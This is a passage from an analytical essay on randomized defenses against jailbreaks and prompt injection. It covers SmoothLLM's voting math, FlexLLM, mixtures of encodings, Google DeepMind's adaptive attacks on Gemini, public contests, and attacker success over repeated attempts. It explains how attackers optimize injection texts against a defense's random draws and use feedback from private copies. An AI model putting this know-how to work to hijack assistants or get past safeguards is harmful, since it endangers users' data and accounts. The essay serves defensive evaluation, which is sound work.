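Without the defense, GCG succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. When the defense used scattered replacements and more than six copies, GCG succeeded less than 1% of the time on both models. Even two copies, with 10% of the characters changed, cut the rate to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2. Because of the tie rule, an attack on two copies has to succeed on both.

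The results were less consistent for PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps revising a harmful request in ordinary language. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by a factor of two on Vicuna and GPT-4. All of these tests used jailbreaks on models that are now several years old.

Applying the method to prompt injection would require a different judge. A program can look for harmful content or a refusal, but an injected answer may be harmless in itself, like the limerick. Voting is easy when the answer is a label such as "spam", because the code can count labels, but with summaries it would have to determine which ones agree.

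### When a vote helps

Suppose an attack fools each altered copy independently with probability *q*, and the judge makes no mistakes. With three copies, the attack wins the vote if it fools two or all three:

$$P_3 = 3q^2(1-q)+q^3 = 3q^2-2q^3$$

If *q* is 20%, the attack wins 10.4% of the time. The difference between a vote of three and a single copy is

$$P_3-q=-q(1-q)(1-2q)$$

This is negative when *q* is below one half and positive when *q* is above it. The vote therefore helps the defender against weak attacks and helps the attacker with strong ones. For any odd number of copies *N*, the attack wins with probability

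$$P_N=\sum_{t=(N+1)/2}^{N}\binom{N}{t}q^t(1-q)^{N-t}$$

Adding copies makes the effect stronger in both directions:

| Chance of fooling one copy | Three copies | Eleven copies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 1.2% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 24.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 75.3% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 98.8% |

Voting can also make repeated attempts less effective, which drawing a new delimiter each time does not. If *q* is 20% and the defender uses one altered copy per email, an attacker who sends five emails succeeds at least once 67% of the time. With a vote of eleven copies on each email, this falls to about 6%, because one lucky draw no longer decides the outcome.

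The protection from voting depends on *q* for the particular attack, not on the average over a test set. Suppose 10% of attacks work on every copy and the rest never work. The measured success rate would be 10% with either one copy or eleven. The vote would not stop an attacker who finds one of the attacks that always work.

### The guarantee and its assumption

Robey and colleagues prove a guarantee for attacks that add a suffix to a request. They assume the suffix is "*k*-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least *k* of the suffix's characters change and succeeds otherwise. If α is the probability that a copy has at least *k* changed characters in the suffix, the defense succeeds with probability

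$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

This is the same vote from the defender's side, with α = 1 − *q*. The sum starts at half the copies because ties favor the defender.

The share of characters changed can matter a great deal. The attacks on Llama 2 averaged 168 characters, of which 95 were the suffix. If *k* is 5 and the code replaces 10% of the prompt's characters, α is about 99%, and a few copies are enough. If it replaces 5%, α is only about 50%, and adding more copies to an odd-numbered vote doesn't help.

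Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it rarely holds. As they changed more of a suffix's characters, the attack success rate fell steeply at first and then leveled off above zero. The curve they fitted for one set of tests on Llama 2 is

$$\text{success rate}(k)\approx 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

This curve never falls below 1.3%, however large *k* gets. Their own guarantee therefore allows an attack to survive *k* or more changes with probability at most ε. A copy then resists the attack with probability at least (1 − ε) times the probability of making *k* or more changes to the suffix.

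In their example, the developer accepts an ε of 5% and wants the defense to succeed at least 95% of the time. The curve gives *k* = 6, and they recommend ten copies. Their formula gives a success rate of about 98% with only three copies.

I would put less weight on the 95% than that calculation suggests because of how they estimate ε, not because of the proof. They define ε for a single suffix but estimate it from a success rate averaged over many prompts. If 5% of suffixes survived every change and the rest survived none, the average would be 5%, but the vote would stop none of those suffixes that survived. They also assume that the attacker can't adapt to the altered copies, and they tested only jailbreaks on models with 7 billion parameters.

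Neither guarantee covers the request for a limerick. An ordinary sentence is still readable with a few wrong letters, so no small *k* would make the attack fail.

### The loss of accuracy

Changing enough characters to destroy a plain instruction would also destroy the rest of the email. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters and using 20 copies lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. Larger changes lowered accuracy further. When SmoothLLM changed many characters, the model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges counted that reply as a jailbreak.

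Robey and colleagues describe a variant that answers the original prompt when the vote finds no jailbreak. It restored full accuracy on one benchmark, and they report similar protection against attacks. The protection is puzzling because, under the rule as they describe it, the model would answer the original attack prompt whenever the attack failed on the altered copies.

Two later jailbreak defenses change something other than characters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes the trade-off for character changes as unfavorable and uses changes meant to preserve meaning. That should help honest users, but it also gives a plain injected instruction a better chance of surviving. *Smoothed Embeddings* adds random noise to the numbers that represent tokens inside the model and takes a majority vote on output tokens. This avoids a second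 model, but the developer needs access to the model's internals.

### Switching models and settings

*Jailbreaker in Jail* (Chen, Paliwal and Yan, 2023) makes the model itself the moving target. Its system sends each request to eight chatbots, including ChatGPT, Google Bard and several versions of Llama 2. It scores every answer for quality and toxicity, discards those below a threshold and returns one of the rest at random.

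They tested it with only four jailbreak prompts. The most successful prompt worked on three of the eight models, and none worked on the complete system. Random choice can't explain the improvement, because picking one of the eight answers at random would have let that prompt succeed 37.5% of the time. The filter must have removed the harmful answers. A system that always returned the highest-scoring answer might have done just as well.

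Their successor, *FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024), uses one model and varies its decoding settings, which control how the model picks each token from its list of probabilities. It randomizes the temperature, the number of likely tokens the model may choose from and the maximum length of the answer, along with the wording of the system prompt. Before deployment, Chen, Guo and Yan test the settings on harmful requests and give each a probability of being used. The published algorithm gives less weight to settings that led to more refusals, which looks backward for a jailbreak defense and may be a mistake in the write-up.

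They ran four jailbreak methods on five small open models and compared their full method with plain random settings and with one fixed setting. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the attack success rates were:

| Defense | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One fixed setting | 16.0% |
| Random settings | 14.9% |
| Full method | 4.0% |

Random settings alone were hardly better than a fixed one. Most of the benefit must have come from selecting settings or from the new system prompts, and a developer could presumably keep the best combination permanently. As in any mixture, weaker settings can lower the average unless they fail against different attacks from the ones that beat the stronger settings.

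The paper's headline result, a fall in attack success from 74% to 0%, needs correcting. The 74% appears to be the success rate of one attack on a model defended by retokenization. Without any defense, the rate was 10%. Retokenization roughly doubled the average success rate on that model, from 33% to 65%, although it lowered the average on Vicuna from 9% to 2%. Another table lists the full method's results on the same model under different attacks, so at least one of the tables is probably mislabeled.

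### Using every encoding at once

Microsoft's spotlighting can encode untrusted text in base64, and Hines and colleagues mention alternatives such as ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places in the alphabet. An application could pick an encoding at random for each email. In *Defense against Prompt Injection Attacks via Mixture of Encodings*, Zhang, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) instead use several encodings every time.

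Their code gives the model the untrusted text in three forms: plain, in base64 and in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places. If the task is to choose a label, it adds up each label's probability across the three runs and picks the highest total. For other tasks, a fourth call combines the three answers into one. Nothing in this procedure is secret or random.

They tested it on a static benchmark of indirect prompt injection with 50 types of attack and nearly 64,000 cases. The table shows GPT-4o's average attack success rate over the benchmark's four datasets and its scores on MMLU and MGSM. MMLU is a set of academic exam questions, and MGSM is a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. The row for a random choice is the average of the three rows above it.

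| Form of the untrusted text | Attack success rate | MMLU | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 20.6% | 79.9 | 53.1 |
| Base64 | 2.3% | 64.9 | 5.2 |
| Caesar cipher | 6.8% | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| One of the three at random | 9.9% | 64.4 | 24.2 |
| All three combined | 0.9% | 75.5 | 52.0 |

Combining the encodings beat choosing one at random on every measure. A random choice gives the attacker a one-in-three chance of facing plain text, whereas the combined method has two other answers to compare with a hijacked one. The combined method could still fail if a hijacked answer carried an instruction into the fourth call, and a static benchmark is unlikely to test this well.

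Hines and colleagues recommended encoding for the most capable models, but base64 alone cut the score of GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, by nine tenths on the MGSM mathematics benchmark.

### Paying for extra calls

| Defense | What it randomizes | Model calls per request | Attacks in the tests above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Wording, if the temperature allows | 2 | Jailbreaks and injections |
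| Retokenization | Where words split | 1, with more tokens | Jailbreaks and injections |
| *SmoothLLM* | Characters | 1 per copy, typically up to 20 | Jailbreaks only |
| *Jailbreaker in Jail* | Which acceptable answer to return | 8 | Jailbreaks only |
| *FlexLLM* | Decoding settings and system prompt | 1 | Jailbreaks only |
| Mixture of encodings | Nothing | 3 for labels, 4 for other answers | Injections only |

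The counts exclude calls to a judge. An application can run SmoothLLM's copies or the three encodings in parallel to limit the delay, but this doesn't reduce the number of calls. Changing a delimiter needs no extra call.

Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker does most of the computing, because GCG uses about 256,000 queries to find one suffix, while SmoothLLM needs at most about 20 to answer a request. But the attacker can reuse a suffix once it is found, while the defender must run the extra queries on every request, including harmless ones. With ten copies, the defender makes nine extra queries per request, and the total passes the attacker's 256,000 after about 28,000 requests.

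## Attackers who optimize against the whole distribution

An attacker who can reuse a successful text has good reason to look for one that works against most of the prompts a random defense might produce. Attack 3 in the two-format example was such a text. It worked equally well against both formats, though it wasn't the strongest attack on either. Researchers have now run automated searches for such texts against many published defenses. Few of those defenses randomize anything for each request, so much of the evidence about random prompts has to come from related cases.

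### Choosing an attack for its average

Let σ be the defender's distribution over prompt formats, as before, and let *S*(*x*, *d*) be the chance that text *x* succeeds against format *d*. The attacker looks for the text with the highest average success over draws:

$$x^*\in\arg\max_x\ \mathbb{E}_{d\sim\sigma}\big[S(x,d)\big]$$

An attacker who optimizes against the whole distribution plays the best response from the leader–follower game, but searches every possible text instead of a short list. The text with the highest average success rate is also the best one to send repeatedly, because the chance of at least one success in several independent draws rises with that average.

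Suppose the email assistant picks one of ten templates at random. One attack text always works against a single template and never against the other nine, so it succeeds 10% of the time on average. A second text works 40% of the time against every template. The attacker sends the second text and doesn't need to predict which template the assistant will pick.

The attacker can estimate a text's average success rate by running it many times on a private copy of the assistant, with a new draw each time. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 runs put the estimate within about 4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% confidence, regardless of how many formats exist. A 96-bit delimiter has far too many values to guess, but an attacker can sample them as easily as a list of 84.

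Optimizing an attack's average success across the random values doesn't help the attacker when success requires an exact match. With the random element identifiers in ChatGPT Atlas, every forged button has the same tiny chance of matching, and a search can't improve it. With delimiters, a search can raise *w*, the success rate after a wrong guess. A test with fixed attack texts measures *w* only for those texts.

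Indirect attackers already have to deal with uncertainty. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind writes the attacker's objective as an expectation over the user's request and the private data in the conversation, neither of which the attacker controls. A random template adds one more variable to that expectation.

### Random defenses for image classifiers

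The method comes from image recognition. An adversarial example is an image altered, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier mislabels it. Early examples tended to fail when the camera moved. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues solved this by optimizing for average success over random changes in conditions such as viewpoint and lighting, a method they called expectation over transformation. They 3D-printed a turtle that a classifier labeled as a rifle from most angles.

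*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* applied attacks that average over many random draws to two defenses that randomize on purpose. One defense resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, and the other randomly switched off parts of the network. Both had seemed strong because an attack calculated for one draw often failed on the next. The averaged attacks reduced accuracy under both defenses to zero.

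Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that most of these defenses had too little randomness to stop even standard attacks that don't account for it. They also described a trade-off that seems relevant to prompts. A classifier has to label ordinary images correctly after a random change, but the better it gets at ignoring the change, the less the change disrupts an attack. Similarly, if a model summarizes email equally well under every prompt template, the choice of template probably makes little difference to an injection.

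*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that defenses should avoid randomness where possible if attackers have full access to them. Suppose an altered image fools a randomized classifier on 10% of draws. An evaluator who submits it once will usually see the defense succeed, but an attacker who submits it 50 times will succeed at least once 99.5% of the time. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help. Randomness also makes testing harder, because an evaluator can't easily tell whether a change improved the attack or the draw was lucky. Lucas and colleagues report that making defenses deterministic simplified evaluation and didn't weaken the ones that were truly robust.

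Their argument applies to injections that work whatever the delimiter is, but not to those that copy the delimiter, because a fixed delimiter fails permanently once it leaks and an image classifier has no comparable secret.

Theory and experiments also support random classifiers. In *Randomization Matters* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues model classification as a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker who alters the images. They prove that, under mild conditions on the data, for any deterministic classifier there is a randomized one that does better. As with the coin flip between two formats, randomizing helps because a single altered image may be unable to fool two different classifiers. In their experiments, a random mixture of networks did considerably better than standard adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images.

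The experimental claim has held up less well than the proof. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed that the usual adaptive attack can miss images that fool a random mixture of networks. With a better search for such images, they found these mixtures more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained networks. The apparent benefit had come from a weak evaluation, the danger Lucas and colleagues describe.

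A later result also narrowed what the proof implies. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) proves that for any randomized binary classifier, some deterministic classifier does at least as well. The two results are compatible because the deterministic classifier may not be one of those the defender was choosing from at random.

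A short calculation shows why. Suppose an image belongs to class 0, and the attacker's best alteration makes a share *h* of draws answer "class 1". The random classifier's expected loss is then *h*. Now consider a fixed classifier that answers "class 1" only when more than a share α of the draws would. It makes a mistake if *h* exceeds α and not otherwise, and averaging over all thresholds gives

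$$\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}[h>\alpha]\,d\alpha = h$$

The same holds for images in class 1. The random classifier's loss is therefore the average loss of these fixed classifiers, and at least one of them does no worse than the average.

In effect, the fixed classifier takes a vote among the draws. Doing this for prompts would mean running the model on many formats for every request, as *SmoothLLM* does with altered copies of the prompt. A single random draw could be the better choice for a developer who can't afford the extra calls. Also, an assistant's task is rarely a choice between two labels.

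### Google DeepMind's tests on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports tests of eight defenses on Gemini 2.0, including spotlighting and paraphrasing. In the main scenario, the user's conversation contains a passport number, and the user asks Gemini to summarize a meeting invitation that the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the calendar function correctly and copies the number into the event, where the attacker can read it. Google's researchers created 2,000 synthetic conversations, each with a different history and passport number. They developed the attack texts on some and measured success on 500 others.

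Three automated searches, Actor-Critic, Beam Search and TAP, generated the attacks. TAP used only the model's output, while the other two could also use its probabilities. In the non-adaptive test, the researchers ran the searches against Gemini without the defense, then tried the resulting texts against Gemini with it. In the adaptive test, they ran the searches against the defended model. The table shows the success rate of the best text from each search, followed by the number of queries it took to find.

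| Defense and search | Practice without the defense | Practice with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Actor-Critic | 18.0% (31,720 queries) | 82.4% (3,640) |
| Spotlighting, Beam Search | 13.0% (50,075) | 64.8% (25,038) |
| Spotlighting, TAP | 75.2% (4,320) | 82.2% (1,080) |
| Paraphrasing, Actor-Critic | 53.0% (1,040) | 31.2% (12,240) |
| Paraphrasing, Beam Search | 17.6% (100,150) | 4.8% (12,519) |
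| Paraphrasing, TAP | 77.4% (540) | 95.2% (1,080) |

Spotlighting looked strong against Actor-Critic and Beam Search until they could optimize their attacks against it. All three adaptive searches found their best text in fewer queries, but a low query count can also mean that a search got stuck early. Adaptive Beam Search needed only 12,519 queries to find its best text against paraphrasing, but that text hardly ever worked.

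These results don't show that attackers can overcome random markers. Google's version of spotlighting inserted a special control token at fixed intervals, and the paper doesn't mention randomizing the token or its position, so the attacks were optimized against the same markers used to test them. New markers for each request might have made the attacks less successful, though probably only slightly if the markers worked mainly by breaking up tokens, as Google found.

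Paraphrasing is closer to a randomized defense because the second model may reword the same text differently each time. Optimizing against it made two of the searches less successful. In cases like this, Google's researchers suspect that the defended model gives the search a noisy or uneven signal but remains vulnerable to a better attack. TAP's results support that explanation, since it found a text that succeeded 95.2% of the time after paraphrasing. An evaluator who ran only the adaptive Beam Search would have reported 4.8%.

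The defender's loss in the game depends on the attacker's best text, regardless of which search finds it. Without a defense, the best text in this scenario succeeded in all 500 test conversations. Spotlighting lowered the success rate to 82.4% and paraphrasing to 95.2%. Google chose the best text by its score on the test conversations, which slightly favors the attacker.

The two most effective defenses in the test used neither randomness nor secrets. One put a warning against revealing private information after the untrusted text, and no adaptive attack on it succeeded more than 10.8% of the time. The other used a separate model, which didn't see the untrusted text, to check whether the proposed action made sense given the user's request. The best adaptive attack on it succeeded 3.0% of the time. Both defenses suit this scenario unusually well, because someone who asks for a summary doesn't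 expect the assistant to edit the calendar. If the user had asked Gemini to forward some emails and the attacker changed only the address, the attack would be harder for the separate model to detect.

Success rates also varied widely between versions of Gemini. In an earlier test on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which used email instead of a calendar, non-adaptive attacks against spotlighting succeeded at most 3% of the time. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the figure was 33.4%. Flash also gave many empty replies, up to 67.8% for one search, so the defense sometimes stopped the attack but left the user without a useful summary.

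For Gemini 2.5, Google trained the model itself on successful attacks. A collection of attack prompts that had succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 succeeded only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. But when TAP optimized its attacks against Gemini 2.5, the best one still succeeded 94.6% of the time in the calendar scenario. Adding the warning reduced this to 6.2%. Newer models have since replaced both versions, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing reused attacks with attacks optimized against the target model.

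### Twelve defenses, eight defenses and a public contest

Three other large adaptive evaluations cover many defenses, but none of them compares a random prompt with a fixed one. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses:

- three that add to or mark up the prompt, including spotlighting
- three that train the model to resist attacks, including *StruQ*
- four filters that look for malicious text
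- *DataSentinel* and MELON, which keep part of their own prompt hidden from the attacker

They describe no new random draw per request for any of the twelve. For the tests on agents, they allowed an automated search up to 800 queries per attack and recorded how many it needed for its first success. Their results for spotlighting give an idea of how much a marking defense adds to the attacker's work:

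| Model | No defense added | Spotlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% (median 13 queries) | 99% (14) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% (58) | 47% (73.5) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% (14) | 99% (14) |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 96% (37) | 99% (37) |

On three of the four models, spotlighting added at most one query to the median number of queries per successful attack. It seems to have helped on GPT-5 Mini, which was already the hardest to attack. Because the medians leave out attacks that never succeeded, they understate the extra work on that model. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would also produce high success rates on GPT-5 Mini, but they didn't test this.

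Tests of MELON come closest to measuring how much secrecy helps a defense. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a hidden request to summarize. If both runs make the same tool call, MELON attributes the call to the untrusted text and flags it. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the paper and its implementation. Concealing the whole method therefore prevented about one in five of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This benefit is modest, and under Kerckhoffs' principle defenders should not rely on it.

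People did better than the search. Over 500 participants competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they succeeded in all 29 settings that the search also attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of these, and the best individual who attempted them all succeeded in 75%. Participants didn't know which defenses they might face. Their submissions succeeded more often with spotlighting than without it on Gemini 2.5 Flash (43.7% versus 28.8%), but less often on Grok 4 (2.7% versus 10.9%). Those differences may partly reflect who chose to attempt each challenge and how often they tried.

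*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) bypassed all eight defenses it tested, with attack success rates consistently above 50%. Only one of the eight, paraphrasing, could vary from one request to the next. The others were detectors, fixed changes to the prompt and additional training.

Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest came closer to the bicycle shop's situation. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message that its user hadn't requested. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports 208,095 unique submissions from 839 participants. The defenses were spotlighting, two kinds of detector, a language model acting as a judge, and a combination of them. The contest compared these with one another, so it can't show whether changing a marker for every email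 would have helped. It also told participants more than a stranger would normally learn, including whether the assistant had retrieved the email and whether a defense had caught it.

### Success over repeated attempts

An attacker with a low success rate may still succeed by trying often. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* quotes Anthropic's figures for indirect injections against Claude Opus 4.5. The last column shows what the formula for independent attempts would predict from the 4.7% success rate of a single attempt:

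| Attempts | Measured success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The formula is fairly accurate for ten attempts, but with a hundred, the attacker did much worse than the formula predicts. Some targets must be much harder than others, or the later attempts must have been too similar to the ones that had already failed.

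A defense that redraws the prompt could narrow this gap in the attacker's favor, since a text that failed only because of an unlucky format would get another chance. The Opus 4.5 figures can't show how large that effect would be, but they show why a developer should measure success after many attempts, with the random draws included, instead of calculating it from a single-attempt rate.

The setting can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

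*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, lets a language model attack other models over as many as 15 rounds. The attacker can learn from each reply, but the defending model has no memory of earlier rounds. Attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time in the first round and 8.3–19.0% of the time within 15 rounds. Repetition alone might explain some of that increase, since 15 independent attempts at 1% each would give a 14% chance of success.

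Switching randomly between models is useful only if the models have different weaknesses, and the benchmark also found such differences. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall attack success rates, at 8.3% and 11.1%, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and 7% of the time against either GPT-5.4 or Gemini. However, if the defense picks one of three models at random each round, an attacker with 15 rounds would probably face each model several times, which may be enough to succeed against the weakest one.

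*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* shows that a short test can be misleading. Its automated attacker sent ten messages per round and tried to extract three secrets from Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the model's built-in safety filters turned off. After 25 rounds, all the defenses that relied on the model had begun to leak, but none had failed completely. Longer runs continued until the attacker obtained essentially everything or reached 500 rounds. A fixed XML delimiter failed in round 84. Instructions that gave the developer's rules priority lasted until round 247, and rules repeated at both ends of the prompt lasted until round 277.

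Scores stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped when the attacker found an approach that worked. A developer who had watched 80 rounds of near-zero scores against the delimiter would have had little warning. The order of the defenses is less certain than this pattern of sudden failure, because a single lucky message can decide when a run ends. The XML tag never changed, like most delimiters in these evaluations.

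More recent models have lower attack success rates per attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from an August 2026 update to the model's system card, the developer's report on its safety tests. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect attacks by GPT-Red, an automated attacker OpenAI trained. At the indirect rate, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 18 independent attempts. As the Opus 4.5 figures show, the chance of success may rise more slowly over real attempts.

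Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed Anthropic's system card, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, down from 2.09% against Opus 4.8. Testers made 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded, and attempts were independent, attackers would succeed at least once in 56% of scenarios. The result is far stronger if 0.41% is the share of scenarios. Anthropic also reports that the closely related Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. These results reflect the models' training and safeguards and don't isolate the effect of randomizing the prompt.

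### How much practice does an attacker get?

Defenders can reasonably object that most of these tests give the attacker too much help. Google's researchers assumed no rate limits or monitoring, and two of their searches could use the model's probabilities. The owner of the bicycle shop, by contrast, sends an email and usually learns nothing if the assistant ignores it. Even when an attack succeeds, the attacker may not find out unless it sends something back.

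Automated searches depend heavily on feedback. Nasr and colleagues warn that scoring a search only on success or failure hides its progress, "essentially turning the problem into a random search." They therefore also gave the search the model's replies and a rating from another model. Google had similar trouble turning success or failure into a useful measure of how close an attack had come. An attacker who sees only whether a password arrived would have much less feedback than the attackers in either paper.

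Random draws can make it harder to tell which attack text works better. Suppose the shop's owner has one text that succeeds on 10% of draws and another that succeeds on 20%. A standard statistical test needs about 200 attempts with each text to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and sending 400 emails to one person is slow and conspicuous. If the prompt never changed and the model always responded to it the same way, one attempt with each text could be enough.

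An attacker with a private copy can run 400 attempts cheaply, and can even use the same 200 random formats for both texts to make them easier to compare. Researchers at Google spent less than $10 developing a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash. In their measure, the researchers also assume that the attacker submits only the best text, so the victim's monitoring would record one email and none of the practice attempts.

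An attacker's copy of the defense doesn't have to be perfect. In the non-adaptive test, TAP received no feedback from the defended model, yet its texts succeeded 75.2% of the time against spotlighting and 77.4% against paraphrasing. But TAP had developed those texts on the same underlying model. When Google moved attacks from Gemini 2.0 to the specially trained Gemini 2.5, their success rate fell from 92% to 18%. A defender may therefore gain more from a model or filter that outsiders can't query than from a random format they can easily reproduce.

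An attacker can also send the same text to many victims. Suppose the text always works on 1% of the formats an assistant might draw and never on the rest, and the attacker sends it to 10,000 people who use that assistant. If the assistant draws a new format for each email, the expected number of successes is 100. If it draws one format at the start and keeps it for everyone, the expected number is still 100, but there is a 99% chance of no successes and a 1% chance of 10,000. Re-randomization prevents the text from hijacking every user's assistant at once, but it makes some successes almost certain. Which outcome is worse depends on the harm. A company might tolerate 100 altered summaries more easily than 10,000, while a single stolen administrator password could be enough to compromise the whole company.

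Sending the same text to 10,000 inboxes also gives the defender many chances to notice it. An email provider that recognizes the text after the first few hundred deliveries can block the rest, and the attacker has to find another text. The attacker could reword each copy, but some of the new versions would probably work less well.

Limiting attempts can be very effective when attackers have to learn on the live system. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, attackers who got one round instead of 15 succeeded at most 1% of the time. The fixed delimiter in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* survived more than 800 messages, far more than most services would need before suspending an account. A defender who limits attempts still has to distinguish attackers from customers who phrase requests oddly.
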